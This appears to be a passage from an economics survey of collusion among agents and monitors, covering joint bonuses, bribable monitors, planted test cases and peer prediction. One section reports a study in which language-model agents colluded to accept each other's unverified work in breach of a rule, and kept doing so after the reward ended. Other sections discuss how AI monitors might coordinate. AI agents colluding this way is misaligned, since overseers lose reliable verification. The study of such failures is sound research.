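
### When the principal wants agents to stay together

Under joint pay, repetition can work in the principal's favour. An agent that shirks today may lead its peer to shirk tomorrow, and each would then be less likely to receive the joint bonus. Che and Yoo showed that the principal can pay less because of this threat. Kvaløy and Olsen (2005), in *Team Incentives in Relational Employment Contracts*, give the formula for agents whose luck is unrelated. If q is an agent's chance of success when it works, q′ its chance when it shirks, and c the cost of effort, the smallest joint bonus is

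c/[(q + δq′)(q − q′)].

In the running example, q is 0.8 and q′ is 0.4 when the lucky event does not happen. Since effort matters only in that half of cases, the bonus must be twice as large:

joint bonus = 1/(0.16 + 0.08δ).

The 0.16 is how much an agent reduces its own chance of the bonus by shirking while its peer works. The 0.08 is the further reduction if the peer shirks too. When the discount factor δ is zero, the bonus is 6.25, the same as for agents who meet once. It falls to about 4.31 at δ = 0.9 and approaches 4.17 as δ approaches 1, which is the bonus for agents who can sign binding side contracts about effort. Expected pay at δ = 0.9 is about 3.53 per agent, compared with 4.5 under the individual bonus. Joint pay is cheaper than individual pay once δ exceeds about 0.28.

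Rotation undermines this arrangement too. If the principal replaces partners often enough to bring δ(1 − r) down from 0.9 to 0.5, the joint bonus has to rise from 4.31 to 5.0. A principal who pays for joint success should therefore keep the team together.

Yang (2003), in *Short-lived Teams with Mutual Monitoring*, doubts that agents would carry out the threat. Once both shirk, they succeed together less often, and the principal eventually notices. She then has a reason to dissolve the team, so the agents cannot count on a long punishment. Yang also objects that the model applies only to teams that might last forever. If everyone knows which period is last, nobody can punish shirking in it, so both agents shirk. Because they will shirk in the last period whatever happens, they cannot deter shirking in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

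Agents can sometimes police each other even when their relationship has a fixed end date. Glover describes a two-period contract that pays only for joint success at first and then for a mix of joint and individual success. The principal sets the mix so that each agent wants to work in the second period if it expects its peer to work, and to shirk if it expects its peer to shirk. The agents can therefore use the second period to reward or punish each other for their behavior in the first. In one of his examples, where shared luck is rare, the two-period contract costs 15.59 per agent, compared with 18 for relative pay. When shared luck is more common, relative pay is cheaper. Yang finds that even a team with a single short project can police itself if early effort makes later effort more productive, as with co-authors whose paper is worth little until it is nearly finished.

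A known end date can also undo collusion against the principal through the same unravelling, provided the relative bonus is slightly above 25, so that agents strictly prefer to work in the last period. But she shouldn't rely on this, since Tirole cites models from 1982 in which players who are unsure about each other cooperate for much of a game with a known end.

Repetition also affects whether agents can trust the principal. If no court can verify their results, she may refuse to pay a bonus they have earned, and only the prospect of future work gives her a reason to keep her promise. Kvaløy and Olsen show that she has more to lose by breaking it when effort is very productive, so her promises can be credible even if everyone discounts the future heavily. Peer policing is weak under those conditions, and Kvaløy and Olsen find that the principal may then do best with a collusion-proof form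 of relative pay, even if no common shocks affect the agents' results.

### What happened when AI agents lost their reward, partner or memory

Agents in these models collude only while they benefit from it and expect their partner to collude too. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested whether language models behave this way, using an environment that Shi and colleagues built earlier that year. Two agents each check whether a Python function matches its specification. They then send each other evidence and decide whether to accept or reject each other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only if it has received its partner's complete log, which is 2,000 to 24,000 characters long. The agents can exchange only two rounds of 200-character messages, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. But both agents earn 10 points for each verdict that correctly judges the work,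 and the work is usually sound, so they score more by accepting.

Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted, and treated collusion as formed once this had happened twice. He then saved the pair's history and resumed it several times, changing one thing each time. Because every comparison started from the same history, differences in how a pair had begun to collude could not explain the results. He used GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with 15 saved histories for each model and 1,325 runs in all. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

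| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for each unverified acceptance | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Same penalty, with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
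| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Reward continues, both agents replaced | 12 | 79 | 16 |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start collusion. Collusion then continued after the reward was removed. The repeated-game account does not explain this well, because the agents no longer gained anything by colluding. However, they also lost nothing by it, since neither verdict earned points any more. The result shows that the agents did not return to the rule once they were indifferent, but not that they would have given anything up to keep colluding.

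The payoffs make the penalty result less surprising. Accepting a piece of sound work earns each agent 10 points, or 20 for the pair, and the penalty takes away only 10. An agent that considers only its own verdict gains nothing by accepting, but the two still gain by accepting each other's work. The penalty would have had to exceed 20 points to remove the gain from collusion. The effect of the audit message is harder to explain with payoffs. The message named the violation without changing the penalty, and GPT-6-Luna's collusion fell to 19 per cent.

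To replace an agent, Cahyono wiped its memory and left its partner's intact. With the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, so no pair colluded. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73 per cent of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent for DeepSeek and 56 per cent for Gemini. An agent following the strategy in the two-agent example would have stopped once its partner refused. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini became somewhat stricter with a new partner. But when Cahyono told GPT-6-Luna agents about the replacement, they accepted just as often, and none mentioned it in their stated reasons. He concludes that the remaining agent had come to treat a summary as sufficient evidence, whoever its partner was.

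While the reward was still in place, newcomers learned to accept, and collusion returned. Within five episodes it had formed again in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were fresh. For Gemini the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always colluded, even when both agents were fresh. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model, compared with 38 of 90 for fresh pairs of the same mix. The return of collusion fits the theory, because the agents still had something to gain. But each new pair starts afresh in the rotation formula, while here the agent that remained made it easier for the next pair to collude. By contrast, collusion between older pricing programs trained by trial and error tended to break down against a new rival, because each program had adapted to the partner it trained with.

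Wiping both memories when the reward stopped ended collusion in every history, as the theory predicts for agents with no shared past. When Cahyono deleted only the past chat, GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding, but Gemini continued in 45 per cent of episodes and DeepSeek in all of them. Deleting only the agents' private reflections made little difference for any model. In a small pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that remembered only their last five episodes colluded less and less as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, and then stopped.

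An operator can wipe an AI agent's memory far more easily than an employer can replace a worker, though the agent also loses anything useful it had learned. But the effect may not last if the agents are still rewarded for colluding. Fresh DeepSeek pairs were colluding within four episodes, so an operator would have to reset them almost constantly.

Cahyono got the most reliable result by removing the reason for breaking the rule. He told the agents that they could now send complete logs, and gave one of them faulty work. Its partner accepted that work in 0 of 45 cases for GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 for DeepSeek and 2 of 45 for Gemini, nearly the same as agents with no memory. Separate tests on GPT-6-Luna suggest that the agents had learned to waive one impossible rule and had not become generally disloyal. When an auditor asked whether the full log had arrived, colluders admitted every time that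 it had not, even though their partner lost points as a result.

These results may overstate how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono saved only pairs that had begun colluding within ten episodes and followed most of them for no more than five episodes after each change. Persistence also depended on the task. When GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, telling them that the reward had stopped cut collusion to 1 of 25 episodes.

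## Paying a monitor who can be bribed

A principal who can't replace monitors often enough to keep them honest can instead pay them to refuse bribes. How much she has to pay depends on what the agent would lose if the monitor told the truth. Jean Tirole worked this out in 1986 for a hierarchy of one principal, one monitor and one agent. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) restates his model, and the example below simplifies it and uses illustrative numbers.

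### Evidence that a monitor can hide but not forge

The agent's result depends on its effort and on conditions it cannot control, such as how difficult the task turns out to be. The agent knows whether conditions are good. The principal sees only the result, so she can't distinguish hard work in bad conditions from light work in good ones. Events run in this order:

1. The principal offers contracts to the monitor and the agent.
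2. The agent learns whether conditions are good or bad.
3. The monitor looks for proof of good conditions. When conditions are good, it finds proof with chance 0.6, and the agent knows whether it has.
4. The monitor shows the proof to the principal or reports that it found nothing.
5. The agent chooses its effort, the principal sees the result, and she pays both parties according to the result and the report.

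Suppose each unit of effort adds 1 to the result, and good conditions, which occur with probability 0.5, add another 12. An effort of a units costs the agent a²/72, so extra effort is worth its cost up to 36 units. In bad conditions the principal can buy those 36 units for 18, which just covers the agent's cost. In good conditions the agent could produce the same result with 24 units, at a cost of 8, and keep the other 10 of the payment. To get 36 units in good conditions as well, the principal has to pay the agent 10 more than its costs. The agent earns this rent only in good conditions, so its average rent is 5.

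An honest monitor reduces this cost. When it produces proof that conditions are good, the agent can't pretend otherwise, and the principal pays only 18 for the 36 units. She pays the rent only when conditions are good and the monitor finds nothing, so the rent costs her 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. This assumes, for now, that looking costs the monitor nothing and that it would work for no pay. A fixed salary is enough for an honest monitor.

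But a fixed salary leaves the monitor open to bribes, as the flat fee did in the earlier example, and the agent gains 10 if the monitor suppresses its proof. The monitor is then useless, and the principal is back to paying 5.

She can prevent this by rewarding the monitor for proof. Let R be the agent's rent and w the reward. Bribes usually lose some of their value on the way, for example because the agent has to pay in favours instead of cash, so let k be the share of a bribe's value that reaches the monitor. The agent would pay up to R, which is worth kR to the monitor. The monitor therefore turns down every bribe if

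w ≥ kR.

If bribes keep 80 per cent of their value, the reward must be 8. The monitor earns it when conditions are good and it finds proof, which happens with probability 0.3, so the principal's expected cost is 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.4. The monitor then saves her only 0.6, compared with 3.0 if it were honest and needed no reward.

In general, if conditions are good with chance π and the monitor then finds proof with chance q, the expected cost is

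πR(1 − q) + πqkR = πR[1 − q(1 − k)].

If bribes lose no value, k is 1 and the cost is πR, the same as with no monitor, because the principal takes the rent from the agent and pays it to the monitor.

### Three ways to reduce the cost of bribery

The principal can deter bribery most directly through the monitor's reward. She can also reduce the agent's rent, so that the agent has less to bribe with, or make bribes harder to pay.

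She can reduce the rent by asking for less effort in bad conditions. If she asks for a units there, where a is at least 12, an agent in good conditions can produce the same result with 12 units fewer. Its rent is the cost it would save:

[a² − (a − 12)²]/72 = (a − 6)/3.

Every 3 units she gives up reduce the rent by 1. If she asks for 36 − x units, she loses x²/72 whenever conditions are bad. The first few units cost her little, so she should always give up some. The table shows her best choice in each case, with the lost effort included in the expected cost.

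| | Effort asked for in bad conditions | Agent's rent in good conditions | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 24.0 | 6.0 | 4.00 |
| Honest monitor | 31.2 | 8.4 | 1.84 |
| Bribable monitor, rewarded for proof | 25.4 | 6.5 | 3.63 |

So the threat of bribery reduces effort as well as raising pay. The principal asks for about 6 units less than she would with an honest monitor, and the reward falls from 8 to about 5.2.

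In a 1985 working paper, Tirole suggests that organisations often make pay and decisions depend less on what monitors report. A foreman may have no authority to excuse a worker's absence, even when he alone knows the worker has a good reason. The rule wastes his knowledge, but nobody has anything to gain by bribing him. Organisations also let supervisors divide a fixed reward among their subordinates, as with promotions. A supervisor then can't raise the group's total pay by giving everyone a flattering report, though he can still collude with a favourite at the others' expense.

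The principal's third way to cut the cost is to lower k, the share of a bribe's value that survives the transfer. With the rent at 10, the expected cost is 5 − 3(1 − k), so each further 10 per cent of the bribe's value that she can destroy saves her 0.3. The obvious step is to ban cash payments. Favours are harder to stop, partly because they are easy to explain away. Tirole points out that a defence contractor that hires a former official can always claim it wanted him for his talent.

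Subcontracting gives colluders another channel. If the monitor is a contractor who hires the agent, their subcontract can undo the incentives the principal wrote into the main contract. Tirole shows that the principal then does as badly as if the monitor and agent were making secret payments. She should therefore insist on approving the subcontract, or pay the agent herself. In theory these two arrangements are equivalent when she can see every payment, but Tirole suspects that paying the agent directly makes secret cash payments easier to prevent.

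The value of k may change even when the parties stay the same. *A Theory of Supervision with Endogenous Transaction Costs* derives the friction on bribes from the stake of collusion, the accuracy of the monitoring and how much the monitor dislikes risk. A principal who measures the friction on small bribes could therefore misjudge the friction on large ones.

### Charging the monitor for the job

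The reward of 8 is worth 2.4 on average to a monitor who would have worked for nothing. If the monitor is risk-neutral and has the money, the principal can charge it 2.4 for the job. The monitor accepts because it breaks even on average, and it still refuses bribes because the fee is the same whatever it reports. The principal's expected cost falls back to 2, the same as with an honest monitor. This works even when bribes lose no value in transfer. The reward is then 10 and the fee is 3, and the principal's expected cost is still 2.

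Mookherjee describes a more sweeping version, in which the principal in effect sells the firm to the monitor. The monitor then keeps the firm's earnings minus the agent's pay, so any rent it helps the agent claim reduces its own income.

The principal can also offset the cost of the reward by paying the monitor a lower salary. Suppose the monitor needs an average income of F to take the job. An honest monitor then costs the principal F, and a bribable one costs her the larger of F and 2.4. If F is 3, she can pay a salary of 0.6 plus the reward of 8, and the threat of bribery costs her nothing extra. Tirole similarly argues in the working paper that colluders need not end up better off, since a principal who expects them to collude can offer them less.

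The loss returns if the monitor has limited liability. A monitor who would work for nothing and has no money can't pay the fee, so the principal's cost stays at 4.4. If the monitor can pay 1, the principal's cost falls to 3.4.

Risk aversion also brings it back, even if the monitor is rich. A monitor who has paid 2.4 for the job gains 5.6 if it finds proof and loses 2.4 otherwise. Suppose it wants an extra 0.05 for each unit of variance in its pay. A reward of 8 earned with probability 0.3 has a variance of 13.44, so the principal must pay the monitor 0.67 more, and her cost rises from 2 to 2.67. This premium grows with the square of the reward. If the agent's rent were 5 instead of 10, the reward would be 4 and the premium only 0.17, so a principal with a risk-averse monitor has another reason to keep the agent's rent small.

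At the extreme, a monitor who refuses all risk can't accept a reward that depends on luck. According to Mookherjee, the principal then can't leave the agent any rent, and the firm becomes unproductive and unprofitable. The principal still gains from having this monitor if the monitor costs her nothing. In Tirole's 1986 model, the monitor also sometimes finds proof of bad conditions, which the agent wants the principal to see. The monitor needs no reward for showing it and so acts as the agent's advocate.

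### When the evidence is about effort

Tirole's 1985 working paper uses a different model and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. A worker makes pieces, and more of them are faulty when he puts in less effort. The principal sees only that the pieces arrive, so she hires an engineer to count the faulty ones in a sample. The engineer can report fewer faulty pieces than he found but not more, because the worker could ask to see the evidence.

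If the principal can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, she gives the engineer a fixed salary and cuts the worker's pay for each fault the engineer reports. If they can pay each other secretly, only their total pay matters. If the total falls as reported faults rise, the engineer under-reports and they share the extra pay. If it rises, the pair earn more by producing faults, so the worker shirks. If it stays the same, the worker gains nothing from effort. The principal can't learn anything useful from the engineer at any price, so she doesn't hire him.

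Rewarding the monitor for evidence works in the 1986 model because luck decides whether conditions are good. The agent can't create good conditions to earn the monitor a reward, but a worker can create faults. Tirole adds that the engineer becomes useful again if the principal can observe some outcome related to quality, because she can then base his pay on that outcome and give him his own reason to keep the worker working.

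Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, also studies a monitor who checks effort, and finds that collusion doesn't raise the principal's costs when the evidence is "hard", meaning the monitor can't forge it. Timing may explain much of the difference. In the earlier example, the agent receives 1 if a monitor reports effort. Suppose the principal also offers the monitor 1 for proof of shirking. If the two can bargain only after the agent has chosen its effort, an agent that shirked can offer at most 1, and the monitor does as well by reporting it. So the agent works, and the principal never has to pay the monitor's reward. If they can bargain beforehand, they agree that the agent will shirk, the monitor will report it, and they will split the reward. A principal who offers a bounty for bad work should therefore keep the monitor and the agent apart until the work is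 done.

Evidence is "soft" when the monitor and the agent can fabricate it together. In a procurement model from 1999, Baliga found that the principal does equally well with hard and soft evidence. This contradicts the view that a monitor with only soft evidence is useless, which Che, Huang and Zhang (2021) attribute to Tirole in *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy*. Chiou, in *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information*, tests how far Baliga's equivalence depends on the monitoring technology, the agent's other options and the monitor's career prospects. Chiou finds that a monitor's concern for its career may make collusion worse, and that the principal responds by not fully revealing the monitor's record to future employers.

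### Adding an outside auditor

An outside auditor can check the monitor's report. Mookherjee notes that Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) added external auditors to Tirole's model because internal auditors may collude with the workers they inspect.

In the running example, suppose the principal responds to 40 per cent of empty reports by sending an auditor who can't be bribed and always discovers suppressed proof. An agent caught bribing the monitor loses its rent, so suppression is now worth only 6 to it on average, and the largest bribe is worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 to the monitor. The principal can therefore cut the monitor's reward from 8 to 4.8, which saves her 0.96 on average. Reports are empty with probability 0.7, so she sends the auditor 28 per cent of the time and gains if each audit costs less than about 3.4.

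A monitor who has something to lose doesn't need the reward. If she would forfeit a deposit of 12 for suppressing proof, she expects to lose 0.4 × 12 = 4.8, which cancels the bribe. The expected cost of employing her is then 2 plus the cost of the visits. (A risk-neutral monitor with 12 to lose could instead have paid 2.4 for the job, and she wouldn't need the auditor.) The deposit is most useful with a risk-averse monitor, because an honest one bears no risk if the auditor never makes a mistake: she always gets the deposit back. If auditors sometimes accuse honest monitors, the deposit also exposes them to risk, and to more of it than the reward does.

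### Bribes paid before the inspection

So far the agent has bribed the monitor to hide what it found. The agent could also pay the monitor not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds such advance bribes and a cost of monitoring to Tirole's 1986 model.

In the example, an agent that knows conditions are good stands to lose 10 with chance 0.6 if the monitor looks. It would pay up to 6 to prevent the inspection, which is worth 4.8 to the monitor. By looking, the monitor expects to earn 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 in reward, but it also bears the cost of the inspection, c. However small c is, a reward of 8 is no longer enough, and the principal must pay

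w ≥ 8 + c/0.6.

If an inspection costs the monitor 0.6, the reward rises to 9 and the principal's expected cost rises from 4.4 to 4.7. The increase is small when monitoring is cheap and likely to produce evidence. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the principal can ignore advance bribes under similar conditions. Otherwise, she has to widen the gap between what she pays for proof and what she pays for an empty report. They also find conditions under which she can ignore bribes paid after the inspection, according to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper.

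Bribing a monitor before it looks also makes an outside auditor less effective. A monitor that never looked has no proof to hide, and its report that it found nothing is true. To catch it, the auditor would have to check how thoroughly it searched, which leads to the broader problem of monitors who need to be paid to look.

### When tolerating some bribery costs less

The collusion-proofness principle can fail, and the principal may then do better to let some bribery happen.

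One reason is that she may not know which monitors are corrupt. Suppose a share h of monitors would never take a bribe. If she pays no reward, her expected cost is 2 with an honest monitor and 5 with a corrupt one, or 2 + 3(1 − h) on average. If she pays a reward of 8, her expected cost is 4.4 with either, because honest monitors collect the reward too. So if more than 20 per cent of monitors are honest, she saves money by paying no reward and letting the corrupt ones take bribes. The threshold is low because preventing bribery saves so little when bribes keep most of their value. According to Che and colleagues, Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) also found, in a model of this kind, that allowing collusion is cheaper when many auditors are honest.

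Che and colleagues identify another reason, which applies when monitors make mistakes. In their model, two agents work as a team. The result is always good if both work, and it may still be good if one shirks. A monitor then forms a reading of whether each agent worked. The reading is accurate with probability λ, and otherwise it is one of the four possible readings, chosen at random. The monitor can't alter a reading alone, but can with the help of an agent who benefits from the change.

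To prevent all collusion, the principal has to pay each agent based only on its own reading, and give the monitor any wage an agent loses. Nobody then gains by changing a reading. But an agent that worked may lose its wage because of a mistaken reading, so wages have to be higher to make working worthwhile.

Some of these mistakes are easy to recognise, because each agent decides whether to shirk assuming that its partner is working, so a reading that both shirked must be wrong. The principal would like to ignore such a reading and pay both agents in full. She can do so if she stops rewarding the monitor and lets an agent bribe it when a reading indicates that only that agent shirked. The agent gives the monitor part of its wage, and together they report that both agents worked. An agent that the monitor wrongly accuses recovers some of its wage this way. So does an agent that really shirked,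 but it still loses the bribe.

The table uses their formulas to show the principal's total payment when both agents work. In this example, the agents are risk-neutral, effort costs 1, the result is good half the time if one agent shirks, and the bribe is half the wage.

| Chance that the reading is accurate (λ) | No monitor | All collusion prevented | Some bribery tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.00 | 6.15 | 4.27 |
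| 0.3 | 4.00 | 4.21 | 3.76 |
| 0.6 | 4.00 | 2.86 | 3.20 |

Tolerating some bribery is cheapest for the principal when λ is between 0.2 and about 0.43. If the monitor is less accurate than that, she should ignore the readings, and if it is more accurate, she should prevent collusion. At λ = 0.3, the monitor is worth having only if she tolerates some bribery.

According to the collusion-proofness principle, the principal should be able to write the bribe into the contract by paying half the wage to an agent with a bad reading and the other half to the monitor. That fails here because it creates a new opportunity for collusion. When the reading indicates that both agents shirked, the monitor could get one of them to help change it to indicate that only the other did. The helper's pay would stay the same, the monitor would gain half of the other agent's wage, and that agent would have less reason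 to work. The principle assumes that colluders can't profit at the expense of someone outside their agreement, but with two agents they can.

The case for tolerance is narrow, and Che and colleagues say improving the monitor's accuracy is still preferable. The advantage of tolerance disappears when there is only one agent, because no reading is then obviously wrong, or when the two agents coordinate their effort. It shrinks as the agent's share of the wage grows, because cheap bribes make shirking more attractive. They also find that the principal could pay even less by having the agents check each other's work, although agents on complicated projects may know too little about their colleagues' work.

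Much also depends on the assumption that the monitor can't alter a reading alone. If it could, it might extort wages from agents who had worked. In the 2010 model by Khalil and colleagues, the monitor can extort an agent by hiding evidence in the agent's favour. According to Che and colleagues, the model shows that extortion weakens incentives more than bribery does, and that the principal may allow some bribery because this reduces the opportunity for extortion.

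## Giving a monitor reason to look and to report truthfully

Rewarding a monitor for proof works when the principal can verify what the monitor found. But often the monitor reports only an opinion, such as "the agent worked" or "the agent shirked", and nobody else knows whether it looked first. Looking is then a hidden action, like the agent's effort, and the monitor can also lie about what it saw.

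Suppose looking costs the monitor 1 and shows for certain whether the agent worked. A monitor on a fixed fee never looks. If the principal instead pays a bonus for one of the two reports, whether "worked" or "shirked", the monitor gives that report every time without looking. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010) illustrates this problem with a restaurant owner who hires someone to check the till against the bills each night. Paying this person the same amount whatever he reports, as earlier economists had proposed, gives him no reason to lie but also no reason to count the money, however little effort counting takes.

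### Planting cases with a known answer

In Rahman's solution, the owner secretly takes money from the till herself on some nights. On those nights she pays the checker only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. A checker who hasn't counted the money doesn't know which report will earn him his wage. In the general version, the principal secretly asks the agent to shirk now and then, and pays the monitor only when its report matches her instruction.

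Suppose she plants 10 per cent of cases in this way. She pays 1/0.9 = 1.11 for a correct report of "worked" and 1/0.1 = 10 for a correct report of "shirked". The monitor then has three options:

- If it looks, it is always right. It earns 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.0 on average and keeps 1.0 after the cost of looking.
- If it always reports "worked" without looking, it earns 0.9 × 1.11 = 1.0.
- If it always reports "shirked" without looking, it earns 0.1 × 10 = 1.0.

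If the principal plants a share p of cases and looking costs the monitor c, payments of c/(1 − p) and c/p make the monitor indifferent between looking and guessing. The expected cost of these payments is 2c, whatever p is. Half of this covers the cost of looking, and the other half is a rent equal to what the monitor could earn by guessing. Slightly larger payments give the monitor a strict reason to look.

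Planting fewer cases therefore doesn't change the average cost, but it raises the payment for a correct "shirked", from 100 if the principal plants 1 per cent of cases to 1,000 if she plants 0.1 per cent. She can't stop planting altogether, because "worked" would then always be the right answer, so the monitor would stop looking and the agent would stop working. She can get as close as she likes to an agent that always works, which Rahman calls virtual enforcement, but the payment grows without bound as she does. If the most she can pay is 50, she has to plant at least 2 per cent of cases.

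In the single-agent example, a bonus based on results cost the principal 4.5. With a monitor and 10 per cent planted cases, she can pay the agent 1 whenever she asked it to work and the monitor confirms that it did. The agent's pay averages 0.9 and the monitor costs 2.0, for a total of 2.9. She also loses the value of the agent's effort in the planted cases, so the arrangement beats the bonus based on results only if that effort is worth less than 16 to her. With 1 per cent planted cases, the limit rises to 151.

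The principal can save more by asking the monitor to look only some of the time. If the monitor looks in a random fifth of cases, she pays the agent 5 whenever it confirms that the agent worked as instructed. The agent still expects to earn 1 for working, the monitor's average pay falls to 0.4, and the total falls to 1.3. The principal can also avoid the loss of effort if she can plant something harmless, just as the restaurant owner loses nothing by taking her own money.

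Many organisations already do something similar. Rahman's examples include airport security managers who superimpose images of bombs on X-ray screens, police departments that drop wallets of marked money near patrol officers, and employers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who mix in images whose quality they already know. Each planted item has to look like a real one, because a screener who can recognise the artificial bombs, for example, can look for those alone and ignore the luggage.

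Planted cases also address an old worry that every monitor needs another monitor above it. The principal can detect a monitor who guesses, because guesses sometimes fail to match her instructions to the agent. She can't detect a monitor who replaces a thorough check with an easier one, if both would give the same readings for anything the agent might do. Rahman points out that she doesn't need to, because the easier check catches the agent's shirking just as well. Under reasonable assumptions, such as a finite number of possible actions, no further monitor is needed.

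The principal also has to be honest about her instructions. Once the monitor has reported "worked", she would save money by claiming she had told the agent to shirk. Rahman's main model rules this out by assuming instructions are verifiable. In practice, she could record each instruction in advance somewhere she can't alter it.

### When the agent reveals its instructions

The scheme fails if the agent tells the monitor what the principal asked it to do. The monitor can then report the instruction without looking, and the agent can shirk every time. The monitor still earns 2.0 and saves the cost of looking. The agent still earns 0.9 and saves its effort in the nine cases out of ten where it should have worked. The stake of collusion is their combined saving, 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 per case, and the principal pays 2.9 for no work and no monitoring.

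Rahman calls the contracts' failure to be collusion-proof "a notable weakness". He offers two partial defences, one of which is that the monitor may ignore whatever the agent says, in which case the agent has no reason to tell the truth. This equilibrium is possible but fragile, because both would gain if the monitor listened.

The other defence is a modified contract. In its simplest form, the principal pays the agent 1 whenever the monitor reports that the agent worked, even in planted cases. An agent told to shirk would then gain 1 by convincing the monitor that it was told to work, so the monitor can't trust what the agent says about its instructions. This stops the agent from revealing its instructions for free, but the monitor can still buy them. In a planted case, the right report is worth 10 to the monitor, while deceiving the monitor is worth only 1 to the agent, so the monitor can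 offer the agent 2 for the truth, payable once the principal has paid out. Rahman concedes that he can't prevent such a sale when there is only one agent.

He claims that adding a second agent would make collusion-proof incentives possible, and describes a contract for two agents without proving that it resists collusion. The principal usually asks both agents to work, sometimes asks one to shirk, and never asks both to shirk. The monitor pays the agents it correctly reports as working. If it is wrong about one agent, it pays a penalty to the other, and if it is wrong about both, it pays both a very large penalty. These payments always sum to zero, so the monitor and the two agents can't raise their total pay by colluding. But all three could agree to stop working to save effort, unless they bear the loss of output, as partners in a business would.

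A more direct remedy is for the principal to insert a fault after the agent has handed in its work, so that the agent can't reveal which cases she planted. This suits operators of AI agents, who can easily alter a file before a reviewer sees it. But it works only if the agent can't send the reviewer a copy of its original work, because comparing the two versions would expose the planted fault with little effort.

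### Paying monitors to agree

Planted cases require the principal to know some of the answers. A journal editor who wants to know whether a paper is sound, or a government that wants to know whether a climate policy will work, may have no such cases. *Monitoring experts* (Azrieli, 2021) instead studies hiring several experts and comparing their reports, an approach computer scientists call peer prediction. Experts who look at the same thing will tend to have similar findings, so an expert who expects the others to look has a reason to look too.

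In Azrieli's model, the truth is either Black or White, and an expert who exerts effort e finds the right answer with probability 0.5 + e. The experts are risk-neutral and have limited liability. Azrieli shows that the cheapest contract pays them only when all their reports agree, because this gives each expert the strongest incentive per dollar to work.

In his main example, both answers are equally likely, effort e costs 10e², and the principal wants two experts to reach 75 per cent accuracy, which costs each 0.625. She pays each expert 10 if their reports match. If both make the effort, they match with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so each earns 6.25 on average and keeps 5.625 after the cost of effort. An expert who guesses while the other works matches half the time and keeps 5 on average.

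But if both experts always report "Black", each collects 10 every time without any effort. This is also an equilibrium, since looking can't help an expert match a report that doesn't depend on the truth. Azrieli shows that, for the same reason, every contract of this kind has an equilibrium in which nobody makes an effort.

The same thing happens if the principal hires two monitors to check the agent and pays them for agreeing with each other instead of for matching her instructions. She still has to plant cases, or both monitors would know the answer in advance. With 10 per cent of cases planted, she would pay each monitor 1.11 when both report "worked" and 10 when both report "shirked". Honest monitors would average 1.0 each after the cost of looking, but they would get 10 each if both always reported "shirked".

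Azrieli notes that experts who can't communicate may not manage to settle on the same empty answer, particularly when neither answer stands out. Looking for the truth gives them a way to coordinate. The principal can also make the empty answers unstable by adding a third possible report:

- The first expert earns slightly more than the usual reward by choosing the third report when the second says "Black".
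- The second expert earns slightly more by choosing it when the first says "White".
- An expert whose partner chooses the third report in this way gets nothing.

One of the two experts now has a reason to betray the other, whichever answer they agree on. Suppose the principal pays 10.1 for a successful betrayal and adds 0.08 to both experts' pay whenever each reports "Black" or "White". Each expert then nets 5.705 from honest work and 5.08 from the best remaining equilibrium without effort, in which both toss a coin.

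This remedy only works against experts who can't hold each other to an agreement. The pair would still get 10.08 each by always reporting "Black", and the first expert would gain only 0.02 by betraying the second. If they expect to work together again and would respond to a betrayal by going back to honest work, collusion survives whenever the discount factor is above about 0.005. AI monitors may not need an agreement, because two copies of the same model could favour the same empty answer.

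A principal who eventually learns the truth is in a stronger position. Azrieli reports that Khanna and colleagues (2015) designed a contract that rewards experts both for being right and for disagreeing with each other. Honest work is then the only equilibrium, even if the experts can talk before they report.

### Which coalitions the payments can resist

The empty answers are so profitable because the principal pays most for perfect agreement. Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, point out that even good products sometimes fail, so perfect agreement among customers is suspicious. They propose paying for a report when all but one of the others agree with it.

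In one example, customers rate a plumber. A good plumber satisfies 90 per cent of customers, a bad one satisfies 15 per cent, and four plumbers in five are good. A satisfied customer puts the probability that the next one will be satisfied at 0.87, and a dissatisfied customer puts it at 0.39. The principal can therefore compare two customers' reports and pay only when their reports match, giving 1.54 if both are positive and 2.62 if both are negative. An honest report then earns 1 more on average than a false one, whatever the customer experienced. But if all customers always complain, each of them gets 2.62.

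Their remedy needs at least four reporters, because it must pay a customer when most of the others give the same report, but not when all of them do. With four customers, the principal can pay for a report when exactly two of the other three match it, so customers who all give the same answer get nothing. In the plumber example, their formulas put the payment at about 6.3 for a positive report and 12.4 for a negative one. An honest report then costs 1.82 on average, compared with 1.15 under the cheapest contract for four customers, which pays only when all four agree.

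How much protection such payments can offer depends on who colludes and how.

| Coalition | What the payments can achieve |
|---|---|
| Everyone, all following the same reporting rule, no side payments | Honesty can be the only equilibrium |
| Everyone, with different rules for different members, no side payments | Dishonest equilibria always exist, but the principal can make honesty more attractive to at least some members |
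| Everyone, coordinating after they have seen the service | No protection |
| Everyone, with side payments | No protection |
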